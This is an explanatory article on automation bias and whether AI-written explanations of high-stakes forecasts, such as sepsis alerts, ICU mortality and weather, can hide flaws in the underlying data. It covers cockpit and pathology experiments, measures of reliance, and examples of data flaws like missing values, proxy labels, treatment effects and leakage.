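# Automation bias and AI-written explanations that hide data flaws in high-stakes forecasts

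## How forecasts come with written explanations, and why that may be a problem

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contrary information too little. It matters most where people act on forecasts, such as a hospital's forecast of whether a patient will die, a lender's of whether a borrower will default, or a weather service's of next week's rain. For some of these forecasts, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, now writes a paragraph explaining the number. The data behind the number may be wrong, and a reader who finds the explanation sensible may never check them.

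In intensive care, statistical models often rank patients by risk better than the older severity scores do. But according to *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), the practical obstacle to using them is that clinicians may not be able to follow why a model rated a particular patient as high-risk. A ranked list of variables does not give clinicians the account of the illness that they use to check a result and pass it on to colleagues, which helps explain the demand for written explanations.

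### From data to decision

A forecast is a number or probability stated for something not yet known. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) write the forecast of an event as P(Z = 1 | I), the probability that event Z happens given the information I available at the time of the forecast. Any flaw in I carries over into the probability.

A single probability is hard to judge right or wrong. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that proves little. Over a hundred such days, it should rain on about seventy. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated chances match the observed frequencies. Calibration alone is a low standard, since someone who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning can meet it without helping anyone plan their day.

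In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) built a small example of a system that turns raw data into a written explanation of a forecast. They added up about two million minute-by-minute readings of one French household's electricity use into weekly totals, and trained several models to forecast the next week from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of holidays. For most of the models, a second program computed feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input pushed the forecast up or down. A typical output might give last week's use +0.23, the week of the year −0.15 and holidays +0.08. Few householders could interpret these scores, so the researchers gave a language model the forecast, the inputs, the attributions and some figures on the forecasting model's past accuracy, and told it to explain the forecast to a non-technical person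 in at most 200 words.

The best-known method of attribution, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a sum fairly among players. For each input it compares the model's output with and without that input, over every combination of the other inputs, and takes a weighted average of the differences. The scores then add up exactly:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the forecast, φ₀ is a baseline forecast and each remaining φ is the attribution for one input. Suppose the baseline risk of death is 10% and the forecast for one patient is 24%. The attributions must then sum to 14 percentage points, say 9 for low blood pressure, 7 for age and −2 for healthy kidneys. If the low blood pressure was a nurse's typing error, it still gets 9 points and the sum is still 14. An explanation written from those scores will name low blood pressure as the main reason for concern, which correctly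 describes the model's calculation even though the patient does not have low blood pressure.

In one condition, Lukassen and colleagues left out the attributions, and the language model explained the forecast from the remaining context. Two language models, one of which had also written some of the texts, rated these explanations 4.24 out of 5 on average, against 4.28 for those written with attributions. Human readers might have judged differently, but this evidence suggests that an explanation can look good even if its writer had no information about how the forecasting model reached its number.

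A written explanation can also misdescribe a sound forecast. Timothy Higgins and collaborators at the University of Virginia tested how well AI models describe weather forecasts, using more than 1.3 million examples pairing forecast data with discussions by the US National Weather Service. One model described a trough, a zone of low pressure, over the southeastern United States where the forecast had a ridge of high pressure. Standard measures of text similarity did not clearly rate that text worse than others, according to UVA Research News' *Can AI Explain the Weather?* (2026).

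### Three arrangements

Language models are used with forecasts in three ways, and each creates a different way for the reader to miss a data flaw (a fault in the data that makes the forecast number misleading).

In the most common research design, a statistical model makes the forecast and a language model describes it, as in the household example. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* presents a system of this kind for predicting pain-relief needs after abdominal surgery. Its language model receives only the predicted probabilities and the SHAP scores, and its instructions forbid new diagnoses and causal claims. These limits guard against invention, but they also leave the language model without a patient record that might reveal a mistake. Other designers supply more context. *Explainable AI for mental health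 emergency returns* describes a prompt that adds figures for the whole patient group, such as the 26.60% who came back within 30 days, and the cut-offs between low and high risk.

A language model can also produce both the forecast and the explanation. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) contains prompts that tell the model to act as a loan-risk analyst or a medical expert, give it one person's details, and ask for a short explanation followed by a single number between 0 and 1. With these prompts, no separate program works out what drove the number, so readers have only the model's own explanation. That explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may not describe what actually produced the forecast. Xu and colleagues note that an audit can show that evidence supports a forecast without showing that the stated reasons caused it.

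In the remaining arrangement, a language model summarises forecasts that other people or systems have issued. Weather apps are a familiar example. The model may have no access to the data behind the forecasts, so its summary can unintentionally pass on a flaw.

At two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health, a neural network called COMPOSER estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every hour. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a language model to this system. A score above 0.75 immediately sends an alert to a nurse. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, where false alarms were common, the language model reads the clinical notes and answers yes or no for each symptom on a list, with a "concise justification" each time. A separate calculation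 uses those answers to rank sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it. In this range, an alert goes out if sepsis ranks in the top five and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

In a silent trial in May and June 2024, with alerts hidden from staff, the share of correct alerts rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, and the system still caught about 71% of sepsis cases. The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because the team counted an alert from the new system as false only when sepsis ranked first for a patient who did not have it. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) covers 1,978 alerts from the live system between August 2024 and March 2025. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 18–22% of them, down from 25–30% before the change, and the time to antibiotics did not change significantly.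 Shashikumar and colleagues meant the justifications to make the system more transparent to clinicians, though they describe the nurse's alert simply as a warning that the patient is at risk.

Epic, a large maker of hospital record software, has built a generative model called Curiosity that will simulate a patient's likely future and summarise points such as the chance of readmission within 30 days. Twenty healthcare organisations are validating it, and it may be released much more widely in March 2027, when Epic plans to build it into its record software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*.

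In finance, the best-documented systems are research prototypes. A survey by Xu and colleagues lists several in which a language model both forms a market view and explains it. One of them, FinCon, manages a portfolio using company filings, news and prices, and its developers tested it on historical data. The survey drew on scholarly databases and preprints, so it would miss tools that banks and funds keep private. Its closest example to live use is Prediction Arena, a benchmark that puts real money at risk on prediction markets.

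Some language models now give weather information directly to the public. In July 2026 the China Meteorological Administration released Fenghe, an open language model that answers questions about the weather, gives advice and issues risk warnings (Li, Jiang and Ju, *People's Daily*, 2026). On Google's Pixel phones, a small language model called Gemini Nano writes short weather summaries, according to Android Authority's *Google's new Pixel Weather app turns Gemini into your personal meteorologist* (2024). Google's *WeatherNext 2* describes a separate model that has improved the same app's forecasts. Britain's Met Office, which issues nearly 300 text products, has been more cautious. In a six-week trial with Amazon, it had language models draft the Shipping Forecast, a terse bulletin for sailors. The better of two methods matched the human forecasters' exact words 62% of the time. The Met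 Office has no current plans to put AI in charge of the real bulletin.

### Trust and reliance

The San Diego clinicians dismissed fewer alerts once the language model was in place. This finding is about reliance, meaning what people do with advice, which can differ from how much they trust it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A tired doctor, for example, can follow a score that she does not much believe.

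If the new alerts were right more often, clinicians should have dismissed fewer of them, so more reliance is not necessarily worse. Over-reliance means following wrong advice when one could have done better without it, so researchers can detect it only if they know which advice was wrong. Ignoring good advice also harms patients and investors, and fixing one problem can easily cause the other.

### The argument

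The worry about written explanations comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Forecasts often carry data flaws that do not show in the number.
2. The written explanation usually does not reveal them, because it draws on the same data or is not faithful.
3. Readers treat a fluent explanation as evidence that the forecast is sound.
4. In high-stakes forecasting, readers can rarely check in time.

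An AI-written explanation can hide flaws in the data behind a forecast, and this can harm people who would have been safer with the number alone or a better warning.

Several papers raise versions of this worry. Xu and colleagues write that "fluent explanations can mask miscalibration". *TimeClaw* (2026), which presents a forecasting agent, warns that overconfident use of the agent's forecasts could encourage bad investments and that over-trust could mislead people who monitor the weather. In medicine, *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) treats the persuasiveness of a model's language as a risk factor in itself.

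People also over-trust forecasts that come without written explanations. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) recounts how clinicians unconditionally trusted a healthcare model with a visual display and no generative AI, in cases where its makers knew some of the predictions were wrong. If forecasts without explanations mislead people just as often, the explanations are not to blame, and removing them would not protect anyone.

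Each premise could be false. The first would be false if ordinary checks caught nearly all serious flaws before a forecast reached anyone, or if flawed forecasts were easy to recognize, for instance by their very wide error margins. Some checks do exist. COMPOSER has a filter that rejects out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data it learned from, which can come from typing errors or unfamiliar cases. But the University of Michigan (2024) reported that the Epic Sepsis Model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. Its score may have reflected what doctors already suspected, and a nurse could not tell that from the score.

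A researcher could refute the second premise by planting known faults in the data and showing that the explanations regularly expose them. If the language model has access to other sources, such as the clinical notes, its explanation might mention a contradiction between them and the data. Even if it doesn't mention a problem, a faithful explanation might reveal the fault. A doctor who reads that the forecast relies on a blood pressure of 30 may well check the monitor.

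Testing the third premise requires experiments that give some readers only the number and others the number with an explanation, and that include forecasts known to be wrong. If both groups follow the wrong forecasts equally often, the premise is false. If readers with explanations follow them less often, explanations have the opposite effect to the one feared. Ratings of how convincing people find the text would not be enough to test the premise, which is that explanations change what readers do.

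Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how long a proper check takes and how long the decision can wait. COMPOSER predicts only four hours ahead. UK HealthCare, the University of Kentucky's health system, generates about 2 to 2.5 million predictions every weekday, far more than its staff could review, though presumably only a small share of them require a decision. Yet *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* also cites studies of AI-written medical documents in which doctors, who remain legally responsible, had to spend considerable time verifying even good text. If doctors do the same with forecasts, and finish before they have to act, the premise is false for them and the main drawback of the explanation is the time they spend checking it.

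## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, in research on airline cockpits where computers had begun to plan routes and diagnose faults. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues used the term for the mistakes people make when automated cues replace "vigilant information seeking and processing". Today it usually means the tendency to rely on automated cues in this way, which can do no harm for years if the advice happens to be right.

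People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice from an automated system, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A data flaw can lead to either. If a nurse mistypes a patient's blood pressure and the risk score jumps, a doctor who treats the patient because of the score makes an error of commission. If laboratory results are missing and the score stays low, no alert goes out, and staff who wait for alerts make an error of omission.

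### Experiments in the cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes the main simulator experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their most demanding task was to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

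Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Because both groups faced identical events with the same joystick task, the aid itself must have made people less watchful. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six. These errors of commission have no comparison figure because the unaided group received no wrong instructions.

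Even so, the aid prevented more mistakes than it caused. The students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those who didn't. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, wrote that participants without automation outperformed those with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the figures in the NASA report show that participants with the aid did better over the whole session.

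Professional pilots did no better than students in a laboratory, who might simply not care enough to check. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the computer gave a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Asking people how they would treat a doubtful forecast is therefore a poor way to predict what they will do with it.

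The pilots and students may never have looked at the other instruments, or they may have looked and believed the computer anyway. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which the computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges showed that the other was failing. She stated how reliable each source was, varied the reliability figures across 18 versions, and asked the students which engine they would turn off. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 students, gave an average of −0.01.

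Skitka concluded that people who follow wrong instructions have usually failed to check, rather than checked and discounted what they found. Answers to a written puzzle are weak evidence of how people behave in a busy cockpit, and some of the students did consistently favour the computer, while others favoured the gauges. But if she is right, it matters a great deal whether a written explanation leads readers to check the original data or makes checking seem unnecessary.

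She also tried several remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. A short lesson on automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before.

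### From cockpits to pathology

By 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt had reviewed 74 papers from several fields. They called automation bias "a fairly robust and generic effect", according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. In the medical studies they covered, wrong advice led people to change a correct judgement in 6% to 11% of cases. The review came out a decade before language models began to explain forecasts, so it shows that automation bias is widespread but not how written explanations affect it.

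Most of the early medical research concerned choices such as whether to prescribe a drug. Forecasts, however, are often numbers, and a person can move part of the way towards a wrong number. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied this with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

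The researchers called an estimate correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert changed their estimate to the AI's side of 25%. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in the other 38, which is 7% of all the estimates made with AI. The rate must be higher among only those cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, and that is the rate that matters to a patient whose AI result is faulty.

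When the experts crossed the line to agree with the AI, they thus lost nine more correct answers than they gained. Yet their average error in percentage points fell with AI, from 13.55 to 11.74 without the countdown and from 15.29 to 12.23 with it. Both results are possible because a small move near the 25% line can turn a right answer into a wrong one, while a large improvement far from the line reduces the error without changing whether the answer is right. The experts never repeated the task without AI, and some would probably have crossed the line on a second look anyway, so the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals or all 29 corrections.

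To describe partial moves, researchers use the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and she settles on 30%, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. It is negative if someone moves away from the advice.

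Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.51 on a closely related scale. They cite research in which people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study in which family doctors using AI to judge cancer risk moved about 54% of the way. A weight near 0.5 doesn't prove bias, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually beats either one alone, so moving halfway is often sensible. Stronger evidence of bias is that the pathologists also moved towards the AI when its estimate was worse than their own, though they moved less.

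Time pressure increased the average weight from 0.48 to 0.54. There were 19 reversals in each condition, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with a countdown and 19.4 without one. With so few cases, this difference could be partly chance.

### Neighbouring ideas

Complacency means watching a system too loosely because it usually works. A person can be complacent for a whole career without making a mistake, whereas automation bias shows in what a person decides. The two are hard to tell apart when a student misses a gauge in its red zone while she is busy with the joystick. Being busy cannot explain the 41%, since the unaided students were just as busy. But the experiment does not separate bias from complacency, and students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both omission and commission. For errors of omission,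 the two ideas may describe the same thing.

Alberdi et al. (2009) objected to calling such errors "over-reliance" at all, because the word implies a cause and encourages managers to respond with training or new procedures that will not address every cause. For instance, alerts might change where a person looks even if she distrusts the system, and telling her to trust it less would then do little good.

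Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate toward the first number one sees, even an irrelevant one. The pathologist who moves from 20% to 30% after seeing the AI's 40% might have moved just as far after seeing a colleague's guess of 40%. An experimenter could test this by showing other experts the same number attributed to a different source. Rosbach and colleagues did not do this, and treated anchoring as part of automation bias. The remedy may depend on the cause. If the number itself causes the shift, warnings about AI will not help much, and it may be better to hide the number until the expert has made an estimate.

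In three Dutch studies, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave people numerical predictions about teachers and varied whether an algorithm or a human expert had supposedly produced them. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* reports that people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the studies, and that they followed it less in the one with civil servants. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, at least in that setting, but it does not show that people gave the predictions the right weight, because they can also defer too much to a human expert.

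Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject good automated advice. Ibrahim and colleagues say its causes include bad experiences with past errors and people's overestimates of their own ability. Skitka's students came close to showing both failures. On average they thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

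Justified deference is harder to separate from bias. Suppose a junior doctor follows a risk score that is right nine times out of ten, and it is wrong about this patient. If she had no better information and no time to get any, her decision was reasonable, and she should probably do the same next time. The students in Skitka's experiment did not have this justification, because they had gauges in front of them that they knew were accurate. Most people who use forecasts can check them better than the doctor could, but not as well as the students could.

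### Measuring reliance on yes/no forecasts

The simplest measure is how often people agree with the AI, but agreement doesn't show whether they relied on its advice or judged it well. A doctor may have reached the same answer alone, and someone who accepts every forecast from an accurate system will usually be right, even without checking any of them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people can tell right advice from wrong and follow only the right advice.

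Most such studies ask people for an answer, show them the AI's answer, and then ask again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out one measure that this makes possible, the switching rate: among cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, the share in which the person changed to the AI's answer. It still mixes wise changes with foolish ones. Schemmer and colleagues separated them in 2023 with two measures, whose formulas appear in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024). In words, they are:

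- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched to a correct answer / all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept a correct answer / all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

For example, a doctor might judge whether each of 100 patients will need intensive care, then see an AI's forecast and answer again.

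| Before the advice | Patients | Correct after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and AI both right | 65 | 65 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 20 | 14 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Doctor and AI both wrong | 5 | 0 |

Her RAIR is 14/20, or 70%, and her RSR is 6/10, or 60%. She disagreed with the AI about 30 patients and switched for 18 of them, so her switching rate is also 60%. Another doctor might also switch for 18 of those 30 patients, but accept 10 of the 20 correct forecasts and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. His switching rate would be the same, but he would end with 77 correct answers, compared with her 85.

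Neither RAIR nor RSR counts the cases in the last row of the table, which are important for data flaws. If a patient's record contains a wrong blood pressure, the doctor and the AI may both read it and make the same mistake. Because they agree, the case is left out of both measures. A doctor could therefore have a perfect RSR and still miss every flaw that appears in both her information and the AI's.

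Laboratory results may not fully carry over to practice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and 20 used a procedure with several steps, such as asking for an answer before and after the advice. Having to commit to an answer first may make people more careful, but in a hospital the score is often on the screen before the doctor has formed an opinion.

### When review improves a forecast

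To decide whether a person should review an AI's yes/no forecasts at all, three quantities are enough. Let e be the AI's error rate, h the share of its errors that the person fixes, and f the share of its correct forecasts that the person spoils. Fixing errors adds h × e to accuracy, and spoiling correct forecasts takes away f × (1 − e). So:

change in accuracy = h × e − f × (1 − e)

If an AI's forecasts are wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer fixes 40% of the errors, the fixes add 4 percentage points to accuracy. If she also changes 10% of the correct forecasts to wrong ones, she loses 9 points, and accuracy falls from 90% to 85% overall. If she changes only 2% of them, the loss is 1.8 points and accuracy rises to 92.2%. The gains and losses cancel when she changes about 4.4% of the correct forecasts. This threshold is low because the AI makes nine correct forecasts for every wrong one.

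A value of 0.4 for h is realistic. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation. That figure alone doesn't show whether their overrides did more good than harm, because it doesn't determine f. Many studies of automation bias have the same weakness because they count the wrong advice that people accept but give less weight to the right advice that they reject.

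In Skitka's experiment, the aid handled 12 of 100 events wrongly, so e is 0.12. Her averages imply that students avoided the aid's mistake in 5.64 of those 12 cases, which makes h about 0.47, and failed to respond correctly to 4.97 of the other 88, which makes f about 0.056. The formula gives a gain of about 0.7 percentage points, since the students scored 88.67 and would have scored 88 by always obeying the aid. The true gain may be smaller, because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as a success, even a wrong one.

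These calculations support the objection that deferring to a good forecaster is not a bias. A reviewer who fixes 40% of errors but spoils 10% of correct forecasts would be more accurate if they accepted every forecast. The doctor in the table improves from 75 correct answers to 85 with the AI, but the AI alone was also right about 85 patients. Review becomes harder to justify as forecasts improve. If the AI's error rate drops to 2%, even the careful reviewer who spoils only 2% of correct forecasts will lower accuracy from 98% to 96.8%.

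But the objection relies on an average error rate, and data flaws are not spread evenly. Suppose a hospital changes the units in which it records a laboratory test, and for the next week the AI is wrong about half of the affected patients. The careful reviewer would then raise accuracy from 50% to 69%. Someone who had reasonably learned to accept every forecast, because the AI was usually right, would be wrong about half of these patients. The score on the screen would look the same as in a normal week. Deference is therefore reasonable only if people have some other way to find out that the data have changed.

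The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a case of sepsis is ten times worse than giving an unnecessary treatment, a reviewer who mainly catches missed cases may be worth having even if she lowers overall accuracy. When forecasts are probabilities, a reviewer can partly fix or partly spoil them, so researchers need a score that improves as the forecast gets closer to what happened.

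*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the person was better than the AI, and to lower it when the AI was better. Losses were typical in tasks that involved making a decision, as most users of forecasts must.

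AI forecasters have improved a great deal since those experiments. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reported that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small that spring, but a year earlier it was 20 points. On questions like these, a typical reviewer who is less skilled than the professionals can no longer assume that her judgement is better than the machine's.

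The professionals and the bots may still make different mistakes despite their equal scores, in which case each could correct the other. A reviewer needs some information that the AI lacks and a good sense of when to use it. For example, a nurse who can see that a patient is sitting up and talking may be right to doubt an alarming score, even if the system that produced it is more accurate than she is on average.

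## Data flaws that do not show in the forecast

Many people who use a forecast see only the number, unlike a nurse at the bedside, who also sees the patient. The first premise of the argument is that they often cannot tell from the number that the data are flawed. An invented example shows how this can happen.

A hospital's five wards each admit 20 patients a day. Every morning, a model forecasts the hospital's admissions by averaging the last seven days' totals, which normally gives 100. Then one ward's data feed fails for a week, and the database stores the missing figures as zeros. The forecast falls by about three a day until it reaches 80. A language model that has only the daily totals could explain this as "a continuing decline after the holidays". The hospital then brings in enough staff for only 80 patients, although 100 are still arriving each day.

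A forecast of 80 looks plausible because a hospital of this size could easily have a quiet week. An error margin based on recent variation would not reveal the fault, since by then the last seven totals are all exactly 80. Comparing the forecasts with recorded admissions would even be reassuring while the feed is down, because the records leave out the same ward and the forecasts get closer to them every day. But counting the wards that reported would show four instead of five on the first morning. A phone call would then establish whether the ward had really closed, in which case 80 is right.

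### Faults in the measurements

Real medical data also contain missing values stored as zeros. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) examined the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 91% of whom had a heart rate recorded as 0. The zero meant that nobody had measured the rate or that staff had assumed it was normal. Most patients also had a 0 for a blood test of kidney function, and the researchers' model gave these patients a lower risk of death, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. That pattern is useful, but if a laboratory loses a very ill patient's result, the model lowers that patient's predicted risk too. An analyst can find such zeros by counting them in each column and checking whether a living patient could have that value.

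A stuck sensor keeps sending its last reading. If a river gauge sticks at 2.1 metres while the water rises, the flood forecast stays low but looks plausible, because 2.1 metres is a normal level. Forecasters can detect the fault by looking for readings that stay identical for longer than real ones do.

Recalibration is harder to spot because the readings keep varying. Suppose a hospital buys new blood pressure monitors that read five points lower than the old ones. The model was trained on readings from the old monitors, so every patient appears slightly sicker, but no single reading looks wrong. An analyst can find the shift by comparing average readings before and after each equipment change, or by measuring the same patients with both monitors.

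Official figures can change after publication. A statistics office might report that the economy grew by 0.2% in a quarter, then revise that a year later to a 0.3% contraction. A forecast made in the meantime would treat a shrinking economy as a growing one. Revisions also distort tests of a model. A developer who tests a model on today's version of the historical figures gives it corrections that no forecaster had at the time, and will probably overestimate its accuracy. Developers can avoid this by keeping a dated copy of every release and testing each forecast with only the copies available on the forecast's date.

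### Wrong labels and proxy outcomes

A model learns to predict labels, which are the outcomes recorded for past cases and can differ from what really happened. Experts still debate how to define sepsis, so developers must choose a rule for when it began, and many use Sepsis-3. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model that warned four hours before that onset would be early according to its labels but, on average, three hours later than these clinicians recommended treatment. Eight cases are too few to settle the size of the gap. A hospital can check its own labels by asking clinicians to judge when sepsis began in a sample of cases, without showing them the labels.

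A proxy outcome is a measurable outcome that developers use in place of the one they want to forecast. American health systems, for example, have used forecasts of a patient's future costs to decide who needs extra care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* explains that Black patients typically have lower costs because they are less likely to seek or receive care. A Black patient can therefore get a lower score than an equally ill white patient.

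Testing accuracy does not reveal this flaw. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the models predicted costs equally well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered the flaw, found that correcting it would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. To check for the flaw, reviewers can compare each group's scores with a more direct measure of need, such as the number of active chronic conditions.

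### The pneumonia model and asthma

Sometimes the data are accurate but describe the wrong people or circumstances. A selection effect arises when the cases in the data differ systematically from those being forecast. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) cite a study of autism that left out borderline cases. These are often the hardest to diagnose, so the model probably looked more accurate than it was. Forecasters can check for this by listing who is missing from the data and testing the model on them. A treatment effect arises when the outcomes reflect care that people received, and someone then uses the forecast to decide whether to give that care.

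The best-known example of a treatment effect comes from a mid-1990s project, described by Caruana and colleagues, that tried to forecast which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Its most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

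Another model, less accurate but made of readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

Some invented figures show how this bends a forecast. Suppose 25% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die at home, but only 6% die in intensive care. Nearly all of them go to intensive care, so the model learns:

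P(death | asthma, usual care) ≈ 6%

A doctor who is deciding whether to send a patient home needs a different number:

P(death | asthma, no hospital care) = 25%

A risk of 6% is plausible, since about 11% of pneumonia patients died. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not expose the flaw, because the new patients with asthma also went to intensive care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the model suits health insurers, who want to know what will happen under usual care. Whether the data are flawed therefore depends on the decision the forecast is used for. The check is to ask whether each input changes the treatment patients get.

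Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the team asked the project's doctors about the rule, they said it was probably real and explained why. A language model could similarly explain that patients with asthma seek help early and receive close attention, which lowers their risk. That explanation is true, and a busy doctor might take it as a reason to trust the low score and send the patient home. The doctors' explanation instead led the team to distrust the rule, because the team had asked them about a suspicious rule rather than asking them to justify a patient's score.

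Yet the team noticed the rule that asthma lowered risk only because one of its models was readable. They assumed the neural networks had learned the same rule, and they knew ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant patients, for example, might also have looked safe because they received aggressive treatment. The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same rule about asthma, but they could correct it by changing the weight on asthma.

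Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model that is both accurate and readable. It adds up a contribution from each input and from some pairs of inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the risk of death, β₀ sets the baseline and each f is a graph that an expert can inspect. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risks, which went unnoticed in the original project and may have the same cause. An expert can flatten or redraw any of these graphs without retraining the model. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests, which are much harder to inspect.

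Inspecting a model's graphs reveals more than an explanation of one patient's score, because each graph covers every patient. It also takes more work. The pneumonia model had 56 graphs, but a model the same researchers built to forecast hospital readmissions had more than 4,000, and they did not try to examine them all.

### Information from the future

Leakage of future information happens when a developer trains or tests a model on something that nobody will know at the time of a real forecast. The model does well in tests but worse in use, where its forecasts look just as plausible. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Language models that have memorised the outcomes they "forecast" have a version of the same flaw.

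Results that are too good sometimes reveal leakage. In *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), models that predicted which engineering students would drop out performed perfectly at first, which led the researchers to two administrative variables that dated from after the outcome. But a smaller leak can produce results that look normal. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) compared several models with and without leakage. Without it, their accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 97.5%. When the inputs included measurements that define the disease, every model reached at least 98.75%. When the inputs were only correlated with the diagnostic criteria, the weakest model gained five points and reached 97.5%, the same as the best model without leakage, so accuracy alone would not reveal the leak.

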